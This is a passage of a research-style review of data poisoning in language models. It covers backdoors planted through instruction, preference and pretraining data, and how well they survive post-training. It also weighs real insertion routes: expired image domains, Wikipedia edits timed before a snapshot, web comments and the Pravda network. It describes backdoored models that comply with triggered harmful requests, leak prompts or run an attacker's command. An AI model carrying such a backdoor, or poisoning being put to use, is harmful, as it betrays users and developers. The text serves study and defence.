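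Raghuram and colleagues write that dirty-label attacks need at least 25 times fewer poisons, which matches the ratio between the 5% and 0.2% poisoning rates in their experiments on longer reviews. On the short reviews, the ratio is about 11 (181 against 17). In both cases, an attacker needs considerably more poisons if the answers must look right, as Gupta also noted for text classifiers.

The number of poisons needed also depends on the trigger. When Raghuram and colleagues added one of three single words to 3% of the positive reviews, the success rate on the training set's negative reviews was 50% for one word but only 6% and 7% for the other two. At 5%, the rates were 91%, 66% and 81%. The model can learn a narrower rule than the attacker intended. When it was trained with the trigger phrase at the end of reviews, the success rate was 99% with the phrase at the end of test reviews, 68%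 at the start and 35% at a random position.

Pretraining poison avoids this trade-off. When a document turns into gibberish or changes language halfway through, the model gives the continuation a low probability, as it would a dirty label, but the document has no labelled answer that a reviewer could identify as wrong.

### Instructions, ratings and conversations

Attackers can poison post-training data in several ways, each of which gives them control over different parts of an example. Someone who contributes instruction data may write both the prompt and the answer. Souly and colleagues report that Wan and colleagues used about 100 poisoned instruction examples to make T5, a text-to-text model, treat chosen phrases as negative.

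A preference rater may control only which of two replies counts as better. The developer usually trains a reward model $r$ on these judgments with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse replies to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the function used in direct preference optimization. Swapping the marks reverses the direction of the training update. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assumed an attacker who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the harmful reply as better. The reward model then learns to give harmful replies high scores when the trigger is present, and reinforcement learning teaches the chatbot to write them.

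The poison in this attack reaches the chatbot only through the reward model, so it has to mislead the reward model enough to change the chatbot too. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data seldom affected the final model, although much smaller amounts misled the reward model. In a preference dataset of 150,000 pairs, the size used in the *Alignment Pretraining* recipe, 5% would be 7,500 pairs. It's unclear whether an attacker would need that many. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoned post-training often reported only the poisoning rate and didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

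Some chatbots keep learning from their conversations after release. Microsoft's Tay was one, and the company quickly took it off Twitter after users taught it abusive language. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, studied this arrangement systematically. In their setting, the developer regularly fine-tunes the chatbot on recent conversations, using the users' messages, not the chatbot's, as the replies to imitate. An attacker who opens an account can therefore write some of those replies directly.

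Weeks and colleagues automated the attack with language models that posed as users. The chatbot learned more toxic language from these models than from abusive sentences drawn at random from an existing collection, because the models' remarks fitted the conversation. Chatbots trained on conversations chosen for traits such as empathy resisted the attack better.

Backdoors were harder to plant in these chatbots than in classifiers. One likely reason is that the attacker writes only one side of the conversation. The trigger has to appear before the toxic reply, but the chatbot writes the turn just before that reply, so the attacker can put the trigger only in earlier turns. This makes the link between trigger and reply weaker and less regular than in a document the attacker writes from start to finish. The attacker also competes with honest users in every training cycle.

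### Larger models and harder behaviours

Larger models generally seem easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2025). They found that the larger models learned harmful behaviour from it faster. This supports the idea that adding parameters offsets some of the dilution of the poison caused by adding data.

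*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens while increasing the size of the models, which separates the effect of model size from that of dataset size. The backdoor changes how a model uses software tools, a behaviour that is harder to implant than gibberish. The researchers tested for it after all of post-training and counted a prompt as a success if the behaviour appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a different trigger, a rare string, the rates for the same three sizes were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

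The attack was much weaker with less poison. For the largest model and the rare trigger, one run with 0.1% poison succeeded on 20.0% of prompts. Success fell to 0.8% with 0.01% poison and was 1.4% with 0.0005%. The last two figures come from single runs, and the higher success with less poison is probably noise. Because the measure allows 32 attempts, even 1.4% overstates how often the behaviour appears. If every prompt were equally susceptible, 1.4% would correspond to about one success in 2,300 attempts.

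The lowest rate meant 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. These documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish at every model size, yet they barely produced this behaviour. The 0.01% run, which would have contained about 50,000 documents at the same average length, did no better.

These results show that 250 isn't a general figure for poisoning a chatbot, but they don't refute the near-constant number. The dataset's size never changed, so the count and the rate fell together, and post-training may have removed part of a backdoor installed during pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about the 250 figure, noting that the 250-document result concerns gibberish and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading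 ones.

Souly and colleagues also used smaller datasets. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens are about 23 times their largest dataset, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of those tokens. The standard datasets they tested varied in size by a similar factor, and the number of poisoned documents required hardly changed. Extending that pattern to Olmo 3's scale seems reasonable for gibberish after a rare trigger, but no such pattern has yet been established for behaviours that compete with the clean data or must survive later training.

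## Does poison survive the training that turns a model into an assistant?

It is hard to predict whether post-training will remove a backdoor from a pretrained model. Post-training examples almost never contain the trigger, so they don't directly correct the model's response to it. But post-training can still alter that response, because it changes parameters that the model uses both for the trigger and for other text.

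The calculation behind gradient matching also applies here. Let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's behaviour, so that a low $L_b$ means a strong backdoor, and let $L_c$ be the loss on clean examples. After a small clean training step of size $\eta$,

$$L_b(\theta-\eta\nabla L_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step does not affect the backdoor. If they partly oppose each other, $L_b$ rises and the backdoor weakens. A single step has little effect, but post-training takes thousands of them.

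### Four aims at 0.1%

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to make them helpful and safe, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). The poisons were invented chats written in the formats of five existing chatbots. None used the victim's own format, because an outsider wouldn't know it.

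The researchers tested attacks with four different aims, each on separate models, and counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

| Aim | Trigger | Measure of success | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Share of replies with a perplexity above 100 under another model | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
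| Repeat the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Share of the prompt that reappears in the reply | Persisted, and above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | Share of replies that a safety classifier judged unsafe | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Favour one product, or a false answer, in a comparison | No | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer was the more probable one | Persisted |

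The last aim could affect the most people, because anyone who asks about the two products is exposed to the bias. It's also the one where clean text might contradict the poison. But the poison was very concentrated. Zhang and colleagues used 100 comparisons with 40 training prompts each, and the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens, so they must have repeated each short exchange hundreds of times. They also compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, which doesn't show how often the chatbot would generate the false one on its own.

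The third aim may have failed because the backdoor was hard to learn. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse, so it tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text whether or not the trigger is there. If the harmful reply is already fairly probable, training on the poison may do little to tie that reply to the trigger, as with clean-label poison in fine-tuning. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in general. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. The trigger did have some effect, as it often made the replies incoherent.

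In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) inserted backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of malicious data, and found that the backdoors could persist through later safety training, particularly in larger models. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have the access this requires.

### How clean training weakens a backdoor

More pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor only slowly. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia-6.9B with three mixtures of data until nearly every triggered continuation switched to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell at a different speed for each mixture. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so early decay doesn't reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

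In a separate run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If that pattern holds, going from 100 to 1,000 steps weakens the backdoor about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Clean training also made this backdoor harder to notice, because the model soon stopped reacting to strings that only resembled the trigger.

Fine-tuning can remove more of the poison's effect. When the researchers put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The same amount of clean data had hardly any effect when they mixed the poison evenly through it. The harmless examples contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so a backdoor can fade even when nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

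Training against the behaviour takes far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues used replying in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, and fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. Developers can only do this for behaviour they expect. Most chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they have no reason to train them not to switch to German.

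A backdoor can remain in a model even when its success rate is near zero. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request when $a+b$ is positive, where $a$ is its general tendency to comply and $b$ is added only when the trigger is present. Poisoned fine-tuning leaves the model with $a=-1$ and $b=3$, so it refuses ordinary harmful requests but complies with triggered ones. Safety training without the trigger then lowers $a$ to −4. The total for a triggered request is now −1, so the model refuses, although $b$ is still 3.

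In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in a fine-tuning set (2%), and the model then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback on clean data brought that rate close to zero on all the models they tried. So did direct preference optimization (DPO) on clean data, in tests where they had poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples.

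Sanderson and colleagues say that this later training deactivates the backdoor but doesn't eliminate it. Their evidence is that the remaining backdoor makes a second attack easier. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, an attacker who poisoned only the DPO data had to poison 2% of the preference pairs to reach a 100% success rate. If the fine-tuning data was also poisoned, 1% of the pairs was enough to come close to 100%. A developer who tests only the finished model could not tell a deactivated backdoor from no backdoor.

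Reinforcement learning on practical tasks may be less effective at removing backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied programming agents, which are models that fix software by reading files and issuing commands. The attacker supplies a finished model with a backdoor, so this is model poisoning, but the study still tests whether the backdoor survives the developer's clean training. They tested 100 triggered prompts with one attempt each. After 3,000 fine-tuning updates, the attack's success rate had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

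In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for fixing the software. If the trigger never appears in the tasks, the model never loses reward for how it would respond to it. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with only 100 prompts, the increase could be chance.

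### A backdoor that runs a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extends the approach of Zhang and colleagues with an extra training stage and a backdoor that makes the model take actions. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and trained each to operate a computer through typed commands. All the later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers.

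The attacker wants the agent to run a specific command whenever it encounters the trigger. The researchers counted an output as a success if it contained that command. Whether the command would run also depends on what the developer allows the agent to do.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to plant in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name. An employee of that company might well type such a path, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything once the model is in use.

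With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, and each figure is an average over three training runs. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore did little to remove the backdoor.

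The effect of fine-tuning is harder to judge. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary string succeeded on only 30.2% of prompts, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The researchers attribute the later rise to the model learning the chat format that the test uses. Testing before fine-tuning therefore underestimates the backdoor, so it is unclear how much of it fine-tuning removed.

The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. With the ordinary string, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ended between 24.4% and 83.5%, while all three at 4 billion ended above 87%. With the rare string, the ranges overlapped (0.3% to 9.4% at 1.7 billion and 3.8% to 20.0% at 4 billion), so the trend is less certain. The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

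The poison caused the behaviour, since control models pretrained without it, one of each size, never produced the command on any prompt. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line tasks. On the rare-string prompts with the string removed or replaced, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poison didn't reduce the models' general ability. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

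The controls provide less evidence about what sets off the ordinary-string backdoor. All its test prompts were requests to set something up on a computer, and the trigger-free prompts didn't include the same requests with an unrelated path, so the model may be responding partly to the kind of request. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out tasks such as downloads and installations because these might act as triggers themselves. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore not be entirely due to the choice of string.

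### Showing the behaviour or stating it as a fact

These success rates all come from poisoned documents that state a rule in ordinary prose: the trigger calls for the command. They read as if they were describing how some system works. The researchers also tried Zhang and colleagues' approach, which demonstrates the behaviour through invented chats where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command.

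At 4 billion parameters, demonstrated poison with the ordinary string succeeded on 3.2% of prompts after all the training, compared with 92.7% for stated poison. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that demonstrations teach the model a way of responding, which clean fine-tuning can overwrite with thousands of examples of how to respond. Poison written as statements teaches something more like a fact about the world. Fine-tuning shows the model how to use its tools but doesn't correct the false fact, so the model can still act on it, even in a format that the poison never showed. The model also learned a general rule rather than a list of paths. After fine-tuning, it produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with unseen paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poison.

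This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The stated poison was also more varied, with 50 writing styles against 20, and variety might help a backdoor carry over to new situations. The added variety seems unlikely to account for a gap this large, though.

Demonstrations can survive this training when the behaviour they teach is simple. Zhang and colleagues also used invented chats to teach a model to write gibberish, and their backdoor still worked on nearly every prompt after fine-tuning and DPO. Writing gibberish doesn't require the model to remember a particular string or produce it in an unfamiliar format.

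### One attempt or thirty-two

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works, a measure called Pass@32, makes the command backdoor look much more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A prompt on which the backdoor works 2% of the time therefore has a 48% chance of counting as a success. The paper's appendix also gives the average success rate for single attempts. The table compares the two measures, in per cent, for stated poison after all training stages.

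| Model size | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Even by the stricter measure, the largest model runs the attacker's command about half the time when given the ordinary string, compared with about once in 55 attempts when given the rare string.

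The two measures together also show that how often the rare-string backdoor works depends heavily on the prompt. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the backdoor worked in about 17% of attempts on average.

The researchers defend Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair if the agent repeats similar tasks, but the single-attempt figure is a better estimate of the risk to a user who gives the agent one task once. It also gives the expected number of victims when an attacker reaches many users with different tasks.

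### How much more a harder behaviour needs

In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents (about 500,000 tokens), the rare string made the model produce the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The success rate per attempt was 0.07% (about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts). A similar amount of text fully installed Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor in base models.

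The command may need more poison because it is harder to learn, or the backdoor may have been stronger before post-training weakened it. The gibberish experiments of Zhang and colleagues help separate these explanations, because they also used 100 billion tokens and tested the models after post-training. Gibberish clearly persisted when they poisoned 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models trained on ten times as much poison produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts. The models and the post-training differed, but this suggests that the command is harder to plant than gibberish.

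These results don't show whether the number of poisons or their share of the data matters for the harder behaviour, because the corpus at 4 billion parameters stayed the same size. In additional runs, the researchers gave smaller models smaller corpora, so model size and corpus size changed together. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered and larger models were easier to poison, the largest model should have had the highest figure. A fixed number of poisoned documents may therefore be less effective in a larger corpus, but each figure comes from one run, and runs of the same experiment had already differed by tens of percentage points.

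All five runs with 250 documents gave 0.0%. These results don't contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, because the documents averaged about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in theirs, and the behaviour was different. To settle the question, someone would have to train models of one size on the same poisons and different amounts of clean text, repeat each run several times and test the models after post-training. The study didn't make this comparison.

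The command was also a fixed string that the model could memorise. The researchers don't know whether poison could teach an agent equally lasting behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as writing a subtle flaw into whatever program it is editing. Their training also skipped the stage of selected, high-quality text that many developers now add after the main pretraining, like the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second stage. The slow decay in Pythia suggests such a stage would weaken a backdoor somewhat, but they didn't test this.

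## Can an outsider get poisoned text into the training data?

In the pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider can only publish text and wait for a developer to collect it. Showing that an outsider poisoned a model therefore requires evidence that someone published the text, that a training set includes it, and that training on it changed the model. Reports about real chatbots often establish only the first. A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat a false page that was never in its training data, so a false answer doesn't by itself prove poisoning.

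### Web addresses that change hands

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for places where an attacker could be almost certain of getting planted material into a dataset. The maintainers of many captioned-image datasets publish only each picture's web address and caption, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The picture at an address can change before a user downloads it. Website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired domain decides which picture later users receive under the old caption.

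In 2023, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures, for at most $60. Older collections are more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the pictures in PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. Even a new collection can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

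To find out whether people still downloaded pictures from these lists, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and returned only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the examples, and trained a model on that copy to match images with text. The model put the target picture in the class they intended 60% of the time.

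### Edits timed before a snapshot

The same researchers found a different weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot keeps a bad edit even if a volunteer reverts it a moment later. Snapshots follow a regular schedule, so an attacker could make an edit just before one.

Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the documents in English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves, but compared old snapshots with the public record of edits and reversions. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

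Zhang and colleagues used this estimate to argue that their poisoning rate of 0.1% was realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of Dolma, the pretraining corpus for an early Olmo model, so they calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus. That upper limit is generous. They describe the 6.5% as a share of Wikipedia's tokens, but Carlini and colleagues counted documents, and the two shares are the same only if the attacker replaces whole articles. The attacker would also have to try to edit every Wikipedia article, and Carlini and colleagues expect rate limits and bans to prevent editing on that scale.

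An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents doesn't need a large share of Wikipedia. The relevant figure for that attacker is the roughly 1 in 15 chance that a single well-timed edit reaches the snapshot.

### What changed after the warning

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of ten image datasets about the expired domains. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download tool, so users can reject altered images.

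Most of the alterations that the check rejects are harmless, such as a website resizing its images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard more than half of the pictures still available. Three large collections released after the warning had no hashes.

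For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that editors could correct it first. They estimated that editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The Wikimedia researchers they contacted acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

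Most pretraining text comes from neither of these sources. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, while 97% of the available documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies comments that an attacker leaves on other people's websites.

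They simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release for comments and replaced those comments with question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. They then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
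| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. The chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison in the corpus is therefore

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013=0.13\%$$

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

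Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because the same comment under two different articles makes two different documents. The wording of the comment didn't matter much either, and its chances of passing the filters seem to depend mainly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned pages. When a language model repeatedly revised the planted comments using feedback from the filters, their survival didn't significantly improve.

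Advertisements did not provide a way to get poisoned text into the training data. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, because the archive saves a page before its advertisements load. A crawler that waited for the advertisements to load still captured no text written by an advertiser.

Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training. In a separate test, only 1.2% of gibberish poison survived this rephrasing, while claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Harmful answers often survived too, but their trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents. Rephrasing therefore seems to work much better against backdoors than against plain false claims.

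### How much the comments could achieve

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. They calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, and they consider this feasible with automated commenting.

Both figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. They hold only if the attacker can post on every page that has comments, but in the researchers' own survey, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted comments without an account. If we count only those pages, the chance falls to about 0.03%, even before spam filters and moderators intervene. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues also contained far more poison than a 38-word comment, and only taught the model to write gibberish.

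The effect on finished models was weak as well. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short exchanges favouring one company over a rival. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, those rates fell to 53.6% and 51.3%. At this model size, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. If each attempt to insert a comment has a 0.13% chance of success, getting that many into the corpus would take nearly 8 million attempts.

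Raising the rate to 0.1% hardly helped, and the largest model kept a bias of only 2.6 percentage points after fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues found that a similar bias persisted at that rate. They used different fine-tuning data and also trained their chatbots with direct preference optimization, so the details of post-training may matter a lot.

### How much did Tay learn?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. People often cite Tay as an early case of data poisoning. Users clearly changed what it posted, but it is less clear how much of that change was due to learning.

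Walker (2016) reported in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* that if a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever words followed, which requires no training. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) connects the same function to an apology by Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, who wrote that the company had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Repetition may not explain all of Tay's offensive messages. Ingram (2016) reports that Tay posted offensive messages in response to users' questions and that Microsoft said some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". Those replies could have come from changed parameters, stored conversations or the data Tay started with. It isn't clear from these reports which it was, so Tay is a confirmed case of users manipulating a chatbot but not of anyone poisoning its training.

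### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attack on training data involves Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. In *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy says the network has about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It also says this material enters the training data of major chatbots. The publication of the articles is well documented, but the claim that they enter training data needs separate evidence.

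The network's purpose is partly inferred. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic, found the sites so hard for people to use that it thinks their main audience is automated, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Leaked plans from another Russian operation are more direct evidence of intent. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes these plans, first reported by Bloomberg, for reference websites built to be scraped into AI datasets. Neither the design of the sites nor the leaked plans show that the tactic works.

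### Pravda in the training data

The strongest evidence on training data comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The lab counted pages from Pravda's English-language site in the Common Crawl web archive and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive contains around 2 billion pages.

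DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That goes further than its evidence about Pravda, because developers filter Common Crawl before training on it. Some filter out propaganda specifically. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a multilingual model, describes steps to remove Russian state propaganda from the model's data.

The researchers looked for propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it reproduced the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the test couldn't show whether newer models have learned from them.

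The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. This is good evidence that the text entered the training data, but it doesn't show that the model would repeat the claim to someone who simply asked about the laboratories.

DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, an earlier Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Common Crawl saved most pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, without their text, because the text loads only in a browser.

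Propaganda can enter a training set even if it wasn't written to target AI. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a dataset of filtered Common Crawl text made for training language models. Most of the state-backed text that chatbots learn from may therefore be ordinary state journalism.

### Pravda in live web search

The most widely quoted figure about Pravda comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, according to The Decoder, and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data" and to search results. News coverage described the problem as one of training data,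 as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller problem. They put 13 questions to four chatbots with web search, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, but only four used such a site to support a falsehood.

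All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories, and none to questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the narrow questions concerned data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

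These criticisms are fair and make the 33% a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. The case against deliberate manipulation as an explanation is weaker, because data voids and planted text can both play a part. A false page is most likely to influence an answer when there is little else to find. Alyukov and colleagues also tested on a single day, and the citations they counted show what a chatbot found through search, not what it learned in training.

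Later tests have the same limitation. According to InternetUA (2026), the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models in July 2026 and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from a different Russian organisation. In the reported example, the chatbot cited that organisation's article as its source, which suggests that it found the claim through web search.

To detect an effect of training, researchers would have to turn off web search and ask about claims that only the Pravda network made. They could then compare models whose training data ended before the network grew with later ones. Whether a claim came from search or training also matters to developers, who can block a domain from search immediately but may have to retrain a model that has learned from it.

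### Spoiling the data in protest

Some people want to poison chatbots as a protest against AI. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says they aim to make the chatbots useless, at the risk of collateral damage. An artist who uses Nightshade to discourage the scraping of particular pictures has a narrower aim.

This aim is also unusually difficult to achieve, because protesters would have to publish more as training sets grow. Random text is easy to produce in bulk, but quality filters are designed to remove it, and rephrasing destroys most of what remains. Plausible false statements would get through more often, but other readers and search engines would find them too.

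### Access to post-training data

Post-training sets are much smaller, so each poisoned example in them is likely to matter more. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, fewer than 100 examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. But there is less evidence about whether outsiders can get examples into this data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that most experiments give the attacker access, and Zhang and colleagues note that companies often check their post-training data by hand.

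A contractor has the most direct access and may write whole training examples, but the employer can trace that work to them and compare it with other people's. Someone who rates a chatbot's replies has less control, because the company chooses which ratings to use and many honest users also rate replies.

Public fine-tuning sets such as WildChat and OpenAssistant seem to be the easiest place for an outsider to insert poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAssistant as clean data in their experiments. Poisoned text in such a set could reach every developer who reused the set, though its editors might remove the text first.

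### Has anyone poisoned a commercial chatbot this way?

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a commercial chatbot's training set. The RT article in Llama's training data is perhaps the closest example, but RT publishes for human readers, and nobody has shown that the article changed the model's answers to ordinary questions.

Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains. In one image collection, a single domain had changed hands and now served different pictures, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M.

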